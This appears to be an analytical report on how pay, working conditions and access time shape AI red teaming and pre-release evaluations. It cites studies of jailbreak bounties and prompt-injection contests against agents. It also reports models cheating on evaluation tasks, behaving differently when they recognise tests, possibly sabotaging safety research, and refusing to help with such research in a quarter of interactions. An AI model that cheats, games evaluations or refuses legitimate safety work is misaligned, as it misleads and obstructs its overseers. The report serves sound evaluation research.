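Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that a higher reward will not help if searchers stop because they have run out of ideas. Google's veterans evidently still had ideas for Tier 0. But the later decline in top-tier bugs fits the idea that searchers exhaust the flaws they can find after a reward increase, and that a programme then needs new people or new products to test.

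### When a bonus improves the work

Bounty data cannot show whether the same person does better work for more money, because people choose which programmes to join. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* by assigning pay at random on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

In the first experiment, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Everyone received $0.50. Some could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally did equally well, but cost $1.50 each instead of an average of $0.97. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus made little or no difference, and workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. A bonus for finding every mistake that the others found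 did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Bonuses also helped workers spot differences between pairs of images. The bonuses had no significant effect on how well workers transcribed handwriting or recordings of people with strong accents. The handwriting was mostly easy, so there was little room to improve. The recordings were hard, and workers got only about 75% of the words right, but those who spent longer on them did no better.

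Ho and colleagues call a task "effort-responsive" if people can do it better by trying harder, and suggest that bonuses work only on such tasks. An organiser can check whether a task is effort-responsive by running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting time spent against quality.

AI red teaming probably includes both tasks that depend mainly on effort and tasks that depend on knowledge. Trying another twenty ways around a refusal mainly takes effort. Recognising that a chatbot's advice about a drug is subtly wrong takes knowledge of pharmacology. A bonus won't give testers that knowledge, so higher pay would have to work by attracting people who already have it.

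### Payments too small to help

A very small reward might even be worse than none. In *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students 50 questions from an IQ test. Every student received 60 Israeli shekels for taking part, plus nothing, 0.1 shekels, 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer, depending on their group. The groups paid 1 and 3 shekels per answer did best and scored almost the same. The group paid 0.1 shekels did worst, scoring below the group paid nothing per answer.

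The usual explanation is that a token payment makes people see a favour or a challenge as a badly paid job. But the differences between people were at least as large as the effect of pay. Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis in which the median student got 24 answers right at 0.1 shekels and 37 at 1 shekel, a difference of 13. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles within the 1-shekel group was also 13 answers.

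The penalty does not always appear. In an experiment with 18 groups, DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort?* (2017) found that a very low rate of pay did not reduce effort. Their sample was far larger, at almost 10,000 online workers, according to Mapping Ignorance's *What motivates effort?* (2018). These workers had signed up to a website for paid work, so they may have had less goodwill to lose than students or volunteers. A token reward therefore seems most likely to reduce effort among people who would have tested an AI system out of curiosity or concern.

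### From software bugs to AI flaws

Google can pay by severity because it can largely look up severity in a table that combines what an attacker gains with where the flaw is. Running code on the server behind Google's log-in page earns $101,010, and leaking a user's saved address from an ordinary Google site earns $13,337. A panel can adjust the amount, but researchers know roughly what a find is worth before they start looking, and it is clear whether a demonstration works.

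AI flaws are harder to price because an attack may work only some of the time, people can disagree about how severe the result is, and it can be unclear whether two prompts expose the same flaw. Google says it received more than 150 reports and paid over $55,000 in the first year of its AI bounties, but those totals cannot show how a higher reward would have changed the findings.

Unreliable grading weakens the incentive itself. In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, a worker chooses the quality of work q that maximises

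U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of the effort, and the probabilities are the worker's own estimates. What encourages depth is the difference that depth makes to the chance of a bonus. Suppose the bonus is $5,000, and graders award it to 80% of deep findings and 10% of shallow ones. Going deep then adds $3,500 to a tester's expected pay. If the graders award it to 50% of deep findings and 30% of shallow ones, going deep adds only $1,000. A tester who values the extra work at $2,000 would do it in the first case and not in the second. The developer could raise the bonus above $10,000 to make up the difference, or it could train its graders.

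Google's finding that higher rewards bring more good reports probably applies to AI red teaming too, but the size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Skilled testers who can choose between targets are likely to go where the pay is better. The elasticity of 1.34 for good reports depends on a mature market of professional bug hunters and on rules they trust, and AI developers can't assume they have either.

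### A trial that would settle it for AI

Organisers could test separately how pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. They would invite testers and randomly offer each one either $1,000 or $3,000 for a severe flaw. When those who accepted the lower offer arrived, the organisers would raise the reward to $3,000 for a random half of them. Comparing the two halves would show how pay affects effort. Comparing the half who got the raise with the people who came for $3,000 from the start would show how pay affects who takes part.

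To keep such groups apart, Ho and colleagues paid people a few cents to join a contact list, then randomly assigned them to groups and showed each person only one version of the task. They also checked whether an unexpected raise makes people work harder out of gratitude, which would spoil the comparison, and found no sign of it. But their tasks averaged about nine minutes, and they cite an earlier experiment with longer jobs in which a surprise raise did improve performance. An AI trial should therefore include a smaller surprise payment that does not depend on results, to measure the effect of gratitude separately.

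A test of whether higher rewards bring better findings would have to keep every condition except the reward the same for all testers. The graders should not know which reward a tester was offered, and the organisers should record the hours each tester actually works. At least two graders should score each report independently, because their rate of disagreement would show how much inconsistent grading weakens the incentive.

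The main obstacle to testing whether higher rewards bring better findings is sample size, since severe flaws are rare and a few people find most of them. If 10% of testers find a severe flaw at the lower reward and 20% do at the higher one, a trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer with a running bounty could run a cheaper test by doubling the rewards for randomly chosen categories of flaw for six months and comparing the findings with those in the other categories. Testers would move to the higher-paid categories, so the comparison would overstate how much extra work the higher rewards produce, but it would show whether higher pay can steer people towards the flaws that matter most.

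## How the form of payment and working conditions shape the search

For most testers, a $15,000 bounty is a worse offer than $60 an hour. A tester with a 5% chance of finding the flaw in 40 hours of work would earn an average of $750 from the bounty, or $18.75 an hour. An hourly contract would pay $2,400 for the same 40 hours, whether or not they found anything.

### Who would accept each offer

The bounty pays a tester more on average than the contract if their chance of success is above 16%, since 16% of $15,000 is $2,400. A specialist who has beaten similar safeguards before might have a 20% chance, which makes the bounty worth $75 an hour. Someone who can test a promising idea in an evening and drop it if it fails may also prefer the bounty, because a 5% chance for five hours' work is worth $150 an hour. Most other people would earn more on average from the contract, including those with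 no chance of finding anything, so a developer that pays by the hour has to choose its testers carefully.

The value of a bounty to a tester also depends on their savings. Economists often model dislike of risk by assuming that the value of money to a person grows with the logarithm of their wealth. On that assumption, a 5% chance of $15,000 is worth as much as a guaranteed $701 to a tester who has $100,000, but only $149 to one who has $1,000. A tester who takes the 40-hour gamble ten times still has a 60% chance of earning nothing. Bounties therefore suit people with another income, and a developer that relies on them may miss flaws that poorer testers would have noticed.

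The bounty is worth even less if only the first success earns the money. With twenty equally able testers working independently, each has about a 3.2% chance of collecting, and the average pay falls to $12 an hour. With a hundred testers, the average falls below $4. Each tester also has a reason to hurry and to keep good ideas from the others.

The developer would need about twenty such testers to expect one success, which would cost $48,000 at the hourly rate and $15,000 as a bounty. The bounty is cheaper because nineteen of the testers would be paid nothing. A mixed offer would share the risk. For example, $30 an hour plus $15,000 for a success averages $48.75 an hour and guarantees the tester $1,200.

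### What each form of pay rewards

| Form of pay | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | What it rewards | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | The developer | Steady work, including on slow or doubtful ideas | Testers may stretch out the hours or stay with familiar topics |
| Honorarium | The developer for the agreed work, the tester for any extra hours | Taking part | Testers have no financial reason to go beyond the minimum |
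| Payment per finding | The tester | Flaws that are quick to find and easy to prove | Near-duplicates, secrecy until the report is in, and no record of failed attempts |
| Prize pool | The testers, most of whom win nothing | A high score under the contest's rules | Repeated use of one trick, a rush to the weakest target, and secrecy between rivals |
| Credit or access | The tester | Curiosity, learning and ambition | People who need an income stay away, and others may come for the access alone |

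Bounties can lose negative results, which developers can easily overlook. If six experts each spend 40 hours on a safeguard without breaking it, their failure is useful evidence about the safeguard. But a bounty hunter who gives up after 40 hours has no reason to write a report, because nobody will pay for it. Hourly pay solves this only if the contract requires testers to record their failed attempts.

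Organisers can correct for some of these incentives by paying more for a new kind of flaw than for a variant of a known one, or by giving testers partial rewards. The programmes that have published figures show some of these incentives and corrections in practice.

### Paying experts for their time

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is the clearest case of payment for time. In its 2023 call for members, OpenAI promised to pay people for the hours they spent on a project, and said that even five hours a year would be useful. Testers work under a confidentiality agreement. They are paid even if they find nothing, but they can't count on being invited to a project, because OpenAI picks people to suit each one.

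Most of OpenAI's GPT-4 testers earned roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, even those who worked the full 40 hours made only about $4,000. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them, mainly white-collar professionals such as academics, lawyers and security researchers, largely in the United States and Europe. Presumably most had other work. Some of OpenAI's testers decline payment, according to Sherwood News.

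OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain GPT-4 before launch. But the experts were paid by the hour, so there is no count of rewarded findings, and their results can't easily be compared with those of a bounty.

### What bounties and contests received

Three programmes have published enough figures to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne to test safeguards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Contestants tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules, for instance by leaking private data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026)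 covers a later Gray Swan contest, in which contestants also had to make the agent hide from its user that anything had gone wrong.

| | Sharma and colleagues | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active testers | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Time | About 4,720 hours in total | Open for about a month | Open for three weeks |
| Money | $95,000 paid, up to $15,000 per report | $171,800 prize pool | $40,000 prize pool |
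| Average per person | About $520 | About $86 | About $86 |
| Findings | 113 reports, none a complete success | Over 62,000 successful attacks | 8,648 successful attacks |

The gap between 113 reports and 62,000 attacks comes from the difference in tasks. Anthropic wanted a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field, and its testers had ten questions to get through. A contestant could score by making one agent misbehave once.

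### How testers responded to Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic's testers earned about $20 an hour on average, though the figure could be between $13 and $29 because their hours are uncertain. That is close to the $15 to $20 an hour that Anthropic's crowdworkers had earned a few years earlier, although most of the bounty's testers had experience of jailbreaking. Pay also varied widely. Even if every report came from a different person, at least 70 of the 183 active testers filed none, and they could each have earned at most $50, for answering a survey about their hours.

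Anthropic paid testers according to how many of the ten questions a report answered, so they could earn money without answering all ten. No report answered all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though nine reports answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five.

Most of the best-scoring reports succeeded by exploiting the grading. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected content, and testers found ways to score well with answers that would have helped someone planning an attack very little. This was sensible, since testers were paid for passing the grader. They also needed only half the detail to earn the money, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive to continue.

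One report appeared to be a complete success, but the result came from an error in how Anthropic had set up the system, which let through a little text after the safeguard had flagged it. This was a useful finding, but Anthropic hadn't anticipated it in the payment scheme, because the bounty was designed to test the safeguard itself.

Anthropic later changed the incentives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Anthropic paid more in the later rounds for attacks that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only a few. It added 5% for each answer that reached three-quarters of an unprotected model's detail, which gave testers a reason to continue beyond the halfway mark. It also showed them sample questions with the grading criteria and asked them to document how they developed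 each attack.

Cunningham and colleagues say that sharing the questions and criteria improved the quality of submissions, but they give no figures for this. Under the old incentives, testers found 13 serious flaws (attacks that answered more than five of eight questions) in 695,000 queries to the older system. Under the new incentives, they found five in 569,000 queries to a newer system. Anthropic had also changed its safeguards, and the newer system was probably harder to break, so these counts don't show whether the new incentives worked.

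No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the newer system. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the large reward had not brought out everything that skilled people could find. This doesn't show that a wage would have worked better, because the experts differed from the bounty hunters in more than how they were paid.

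Anthropic's experience also suggests that offering model access as an incentive can attract people with purposes other than red teaming. Anthropic first gave bounty participants credits for using its models, then replaced these with free access to the test system alone, partly to prevent misuse. When Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, they excluded users whose requests the safeguards had seldom blocked, because those users might have joined for another reason.

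### Races to be first

OpenAI has run several bounties that promise payment only for the first full success. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the model answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 version kept the $25,000 prize, and OpenAI said only that it might give smaller awards for partial wins. A tester who comes second after weeks of work may therefore be paid nothing.

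In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme. The higher sum makes a long search more worthwhile, but smaller awards remain at OpenAI's discretion, so testers still can't work out what a partial success would earn.

The top reward in OpenAI's public safety bounty is much lower, at $7,500, according to Briefly's news summary *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a tester must report a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommend a fix. OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. These rules reward reports that engineers can act on and offer less to someone who finds a diffuse problem with no known remedy, such as slightly worse medical advice for one group of users.

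### What contest scores encourage

The 2025 agent contest awarded prizes for the total number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model. The organisers used several leaderboards to encourage different strategies and participants of different skill levels, and added new tasks each week. The prize pool came to about $2.77 for each successful attack, far less than a $15,000 bounty.

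But many of those attacks reused the same ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several tasks and models with very little change. A contestant could score repeatedly with one such attack. These repeats help show how widely a weakness extends, but the 62,000 successes may contain far fewer ideas. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies aimed at the same model and task, but a reworded copy would still have counted.

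Dziemian and colleagues also hid the models' names and shuffled them for each contestant, so that people could not simply pick the model with the worst reputation. Most models drew between 130 and 160 contestants. Contestants could still switch models once they had seen how each one behaved. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average of $86 a head is a poor guide to what any one contestant won.

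One clear advantage of contests over ordinary bounties is that the platform records failed attempts. Contestants in the later contest made about 272,000 attempts and sent 67,634 for judging. The organisers also kept the rest, without paying for them separately. A log of failed attempts is less informative than an expert's account of what they tried and why they stopped, but it shows where people looked.

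Developers seem to find the format useful. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times this year. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty with large prizes.

### Costs that salaried testers do not carry

Developers pay members of their own red teams a salary even in months when they find nothing. Outsiders often go unpaid in such months, and in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) suggest that they bear other burdens besides lost income. The four writers, all at Microsoft Research, compare red teaming with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Social media companies first gave moderation to their own staff and later moved much of it to contractors, often overseas.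 The writers see AI companies starting to do the same with red teaming.

The burdens on red teamers depend on their working arrangements. Contractors and crowdworkers have less job security and weaker legal protection than employees, and few routes to promotion. When a company divides the work among many people in several countries, it also becomes harder to establish who is responsible for their conditions. Volunteers are unpaid and depend on whatever care an organiser chooses to offer. Outside experts may receive API credits, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Organisers may also ask people from marginalised groups to relive their own mistreatment to improve a company's product.

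Employees may be unable to refuse an assignment or to speak publicly about what they find. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees often lack training in the cultural or legal questions that red teaming raises, and they do not claim that salaried testers do better work.

Their essay draws on earlier research on similar jobs and presents no new data. Its account of who bears the burdens is convincing, especially for crowdworkers, but applies less well to a lawyer who earns $100 an hour from OpenAI alongside a regular job. If payment and working conditions affect the findings, they probably do so by determining who can afford to take part. If only people with savings and secure jobs can spend 40 hours on a search that may pay nothing, the developer misses other people's views of what could go wrong.

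### What disturbing material does to testers

To test whether a model will produce racist propaganda, someone has to ask for it convincingly. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team, and interviewed 22. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people there used language, and share that with the team. Others described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and constant alertness to danger. Some suffered moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values. Success could make this worse for red teamers, because a better attack drew more harmful output from the model.

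People who spent more hours a week on such material slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did people who worked longer without a break (0.43). These moderate correlations suggest that the schedule matters as well as the total amount of work, but a survey at one point in time can't show that long sessions caused the poor sleep. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average.

The survey included only nine red teamers. Their median exposure was 15 hours a week, while about 60% of all respondents had 30 to 40 hours. Nearly all respondents were full-time employees or contractors, so the results may understate the problems of crowdworkers with no employer to turn to.

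*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming carries a distinct risk because testers take part in making the material. Unlike a moderator, who sees hateful messages that other people wrote, a red teamer plays the part of someone who wants them. To show that pretending can be stressful, the paper cites a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The stress was weaker, but still measurable, when they communicated with her only through text.

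That experiment is quite different from a paid job testing chatbots, and not everyone finds the work upsetting. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their red-teaming tasks. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* notes that few studies have examined red teamers' mental health or how the risk changes with the severity of the content.

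### Telling people what they will see

The simplest protection is to warn people before they accept the work. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design crowdwork tasks involving harmful content, finds that they have no standard procedure for doing this. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 15 such designers, 11 crowdworkers and three people who worked for crowdwork platforms.

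The workers wanted clear, specific warnings, and some wanted filters that would hide certain kinds of tasks. One task designer predicted that most workers would turn on a filter for sensitive content, leaving researchers short of participants. Another thought a broad "sensitive" label might put off people who would have been comfortable with the actual task. A representative of one platform said asking workers to opt in "gives the company or the employer some cover".

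These are opinions from 29 people, and Qian and colleagues did not measure how many workers a warning would put off. If the designers are right, warnings could affect coverage, because the people most likely to avoid a task about racist abuse may include those who have experienced it, who may also be the best at recognising its subtler forms. More specific warnings would help, since a person could avoid one subject and still test others.

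The form of pay also affects how well a warning protects workers. Workers wanted to be able to stop if a task upset them, while task designers wanted them to finish. Someone paid only for completed tasks loses money by stopping, and a bounty hunter may lose weeks of work. Hourly pay makes it much easier to stop. Workers also wanted higher pay for tasks that are difficult or harm their well-being, but the extra money could also persuade them to continue when they should stop.

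### Whether support improves the findings

The evidence that support protects testers is suggestive at best. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, respondents rated the usefulness of disconnecting from work at an average of 4.1 out of 5, and that of professional help such as therapy at 3.9. All had access to professional help, but only 72% had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. The ratings are workers' own judgments, and the survey did not compare workers who had support with similar workers who didn't.

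Low use of mental health support is hard to interpret. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who concluded that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. People may avoid help because of stigma or fear for their jobs.

There is even less evidence that support leads to better findings, because these studies measured well-being, not the quality of what testers found. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a person's judgment. A tester in that state might underrate a severe flaw, so breaks and changes of subject could plausibly make reports more accurate. The improvement Anthropic noticed after sharing its grading criteria came from a different kind of support, which helps people write better reports but doesn't ease their distress.

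Some measures that protect red teamers could make their search shallower. One red teamer in the *AURA* interviews liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them. But someone working from such a list is less likely to find a flaw that its writers had not thought of.

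## Whether more time produces deeper findings

A longer access window gives testers more time with a model, but they spend only some of it attacking the model. They also build tests beforehand and interpret the results afterwards, and extra time at one stage does not make up for a shortage at another.

### Preparing, testing and writing up

To learn much from a model, testers need tasks to give it, software through which it can act, and a way to score what it does. They can prepare much of this before they get access. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the institute's findings in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. The institute saw no attempts to sabotage AI safety research, but the model refused to help with such research in 26% of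 interactions, compared with about 60% for two earlier models. The institute had pointed out these refusals when it tested the earlier models, so it knew what to look for and presumably had most of its tests ready.

With more time, testers can respond to what they find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses using standard prompts, public benchmarks and other existing tools, but usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons.

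Time for analysis lets testers correct mistakes that make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating. METR's staff read all 27 and judged that 14 were cheating. Counting those as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The staff also found seven faulty tasks, and leaving those out raised the estimate to nearly 3 hours 30 minutes.

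Cheating has since become a bigger problem for this kind of measurement. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) put the time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider any of its figures for this model robust. More runs of the same tasks would probably not have helped much, because the problem was with the tasks and how to score them.

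### How the chance of a find grows with hours

The formula for repeated tries at a prompt also works for hours of testing. If a tester has the same probability p of finding a particular flaw in every hour, the chance of finding it within n hours is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly counts the model as robust to n repeated attacks only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

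Let p be 0.1 for an easy flaw and 0.002 for a hard one. For one tester who works eight hours a day, the chances are:

| Working days | Hours | Chance of finding the easy flaw | Chance of finding the hard flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 57% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 24 | 92% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 80 | Nearly 100% | 15% |
| 20 | 160 | Nearly 100% | 27% |

After three days, more time adds little to the chance of finding the easy flaw. The chance of finding the hard flaw is still rising steadily after 20 days and reaches 50% only after about 346 hours.

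If a system has 10 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, the tester would find about seven in the first 8 hours, mostly easy ones. In 160 hours the tester would find about 37, of which 27 would be hard. Twenty times the hours would bring only five times as many findings, but most of them would be flaws that a single day's testing rarely catches. A manager who looked only at findings per hour would therefore mistake the extra time for a waste.

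The model assumes that each hour is independent of the others, that testers learn nothing as they go, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are false, and they bias the model's results in different directions.

Testers run out of ideas, which makes their later hours less useful. Suppose only one tester in ten thinks in a way that could lead to the hard flaw, and that tester has a 2% chance of finding it each hour while the others have none. The average chance in the first hour is still 0.002, but one randomly chosen tester with 160 hours would now find the flaw only about 10% of the time. Twenty testers with 8 hours each would find it about 26% of the time, because the group is much more likely to include someone who can find it.

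Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose every tester starts out finding the flaw at a rate of 0.002 an hour, which rises to 0.01 after 40 hours of getting to know the model and building tools. One tester with 160 hours would have a 72% chance of finding the flaw. Twenty testers with 8 hours each would together have a 27% chance, because none of them would reach 40 hours.

Both examples use 160 hours in total. The choice between giving a few people more time and bringing in more people therefore depends on which effect is stronger for the flaws the developer worries about, and nobody has measured that for AI red teaming. If the developer changes the model halfway through, testers may keep some of what they have learned, but they must recheck their findings.

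The same formula also helps interpret a search that finds nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's protections against misuse for hacking, sent more than 6,500 requests, and found no universal jailbreak. If its testers had a 4% chance per hour of finding one, they would have succeeded about 95% of the time, so their failure is good evidence that no universal jailbreak was that easy to find. If the chance was 1% per hour, they would have found nothing nearly half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against a jailbreak that takes hundreds of hours to find.

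### How long outside evaluators have had

Some developers and evaluators publish the length of their access windows. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled with help from Claude, collects the published figures and quotes the original documents. Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's own page confirms that access to GPT-4.5 began a week before release. In the most recent case, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

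| Date | Model | Evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks, with more than one checkpoint | METR |
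| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days, with two checkpoints | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |
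| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | None | Ticong |

These figures are hard to compare. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI counted only working days. The access period can also be much longer than the testing done in it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government evaluator, had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 and said this included at least two or three days of red teaming.

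Most accounts also leave out how many people took part, and ten people working for three days do more testing than one person working for two weeks. The cases with published durations may not be typical, since some reports omit the duration. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists what OpenAI supplied but not how long METR had access.

### What evaluators could not do in time

Apollo Research tests models for misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than those dates suggest.

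Apollo found no serious misalignment in its first tests. But the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without substantial new experiments, and that these would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a joint statement with Anthropic, it said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

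Apollo needed different tests, so more hours with the existing ones would not have solved its problem. It could not have prepared all the new tests in advance, because it couldn't know how often the model would recognise the existing ones until it saw the model. In September, Apollo similarly warned that a low rate of misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the evaluation window was limited and the model was often aware of being tested.

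The UK institute reported on Claude Opus 4.6 after its three days, but acknowledged limits to its testing. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, all about sabotage of safety research. It also warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. More time would allow more scenarios, including some about other routes to harm. It would help less with a model that waits, because a simulated scenario might never make the model confident enough to act.

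Evaluators can also lose time inside the window. According to METR's account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received its first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on the 7th, and OpenAI told it on the 11th that the second was final. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. Apart from passages about the early checkpoint, the published results come from data METR collected after the warning, so the first eight days contributed much less to them than the length of the window suggests.

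METR did not finish everything it wanted to do. It could not exactly compare its own software for running the model with OpenAI's, which it attributed to infrastructure rather than a lack of time. It searched 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and hopes to extend this search to all its main tests in future.

METR had ten business days to work on Claude Mythos 5.1 but still called its work "preliminary". It ran only a few tests and relied mainly on Anthropic's own benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. This was enough for METR to conclude tentatively that the model probably could not reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks.

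Evaluators need more than time to answer some questions. METR said in June that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour from its developer's monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The norm of 20 business days

Two documents suggest a minimum of 20 business days for an evaluation. Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes this minimum as appropriate for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, describes it as "often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation when a system is substantially new.

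Charnock and colleagues describe the Code as requiring 20 days for most evaluations. This is firmer than the wording miclchen quotes, though both leave room for exceptions.

An exception for small updates seems reasonable. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a modest step beyond GPT-5 and could build on its earlier assessment of GPT-5. But an evaluator has to either do some testing to find out whether an update is small or take the developer's word for it. METR partly took OpenAI's word, and said that it had not independently verified the company's statements.

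None of the evaluators in the table reported 20 business days of work. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it evaluated for three weeks. It first had access on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether it kept access until then. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the suggested minimum. Anthropic could argue that this model was not substantially new, since its abilities in AI research were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5.

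The norm is also a poor measure of effort unless it specifies the number of testers. One full-time tester works 160 hours in 20 business days and has a 27% chance of finding the hard flaw in the model above. Ten testers work 1,600 hours and have a 96% chance if their efforts are independent. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer window always means more expert hours. In practice, an evaluator with several models to test may spread the same staff more thinly over a longer window.

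Evaluators who follow AEF-1 also disclose how much time they had. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, promises that when it has too little time, it will explain how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. These disclosures help readers judge how much weight to give a reassuring result.

### The developers' case for speed

Developers release models often, so four weeks of testing (20 business days) is a long time for them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and four weeks would have taken up more than a third of that gap. Charnock and colleagues add that a longer evaluation takes up more of the developer's staff time, because staff have to oversee access and deal with problems. The delay may also let a rival release its model first.

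Delay can also reduce safety, because people keep using the older model in the meantime. In OpenAI's internal tests of one kind of prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Delaying Astra would have left users with a model on which these attacks succeeded about 18 times as often. But this reasoning holds only if the new model is safer overall, which the testing is supposed to determine. OpenAI also reported that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor and harder to monitor.

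A third argument is that the model may change during testing. If evaluators start four weeks before release, their results may be out of date by the time the model comes out, but if they wait for the final version, they have only a few days to test it. One solution is to start on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests at the end. The UK institute did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. It tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

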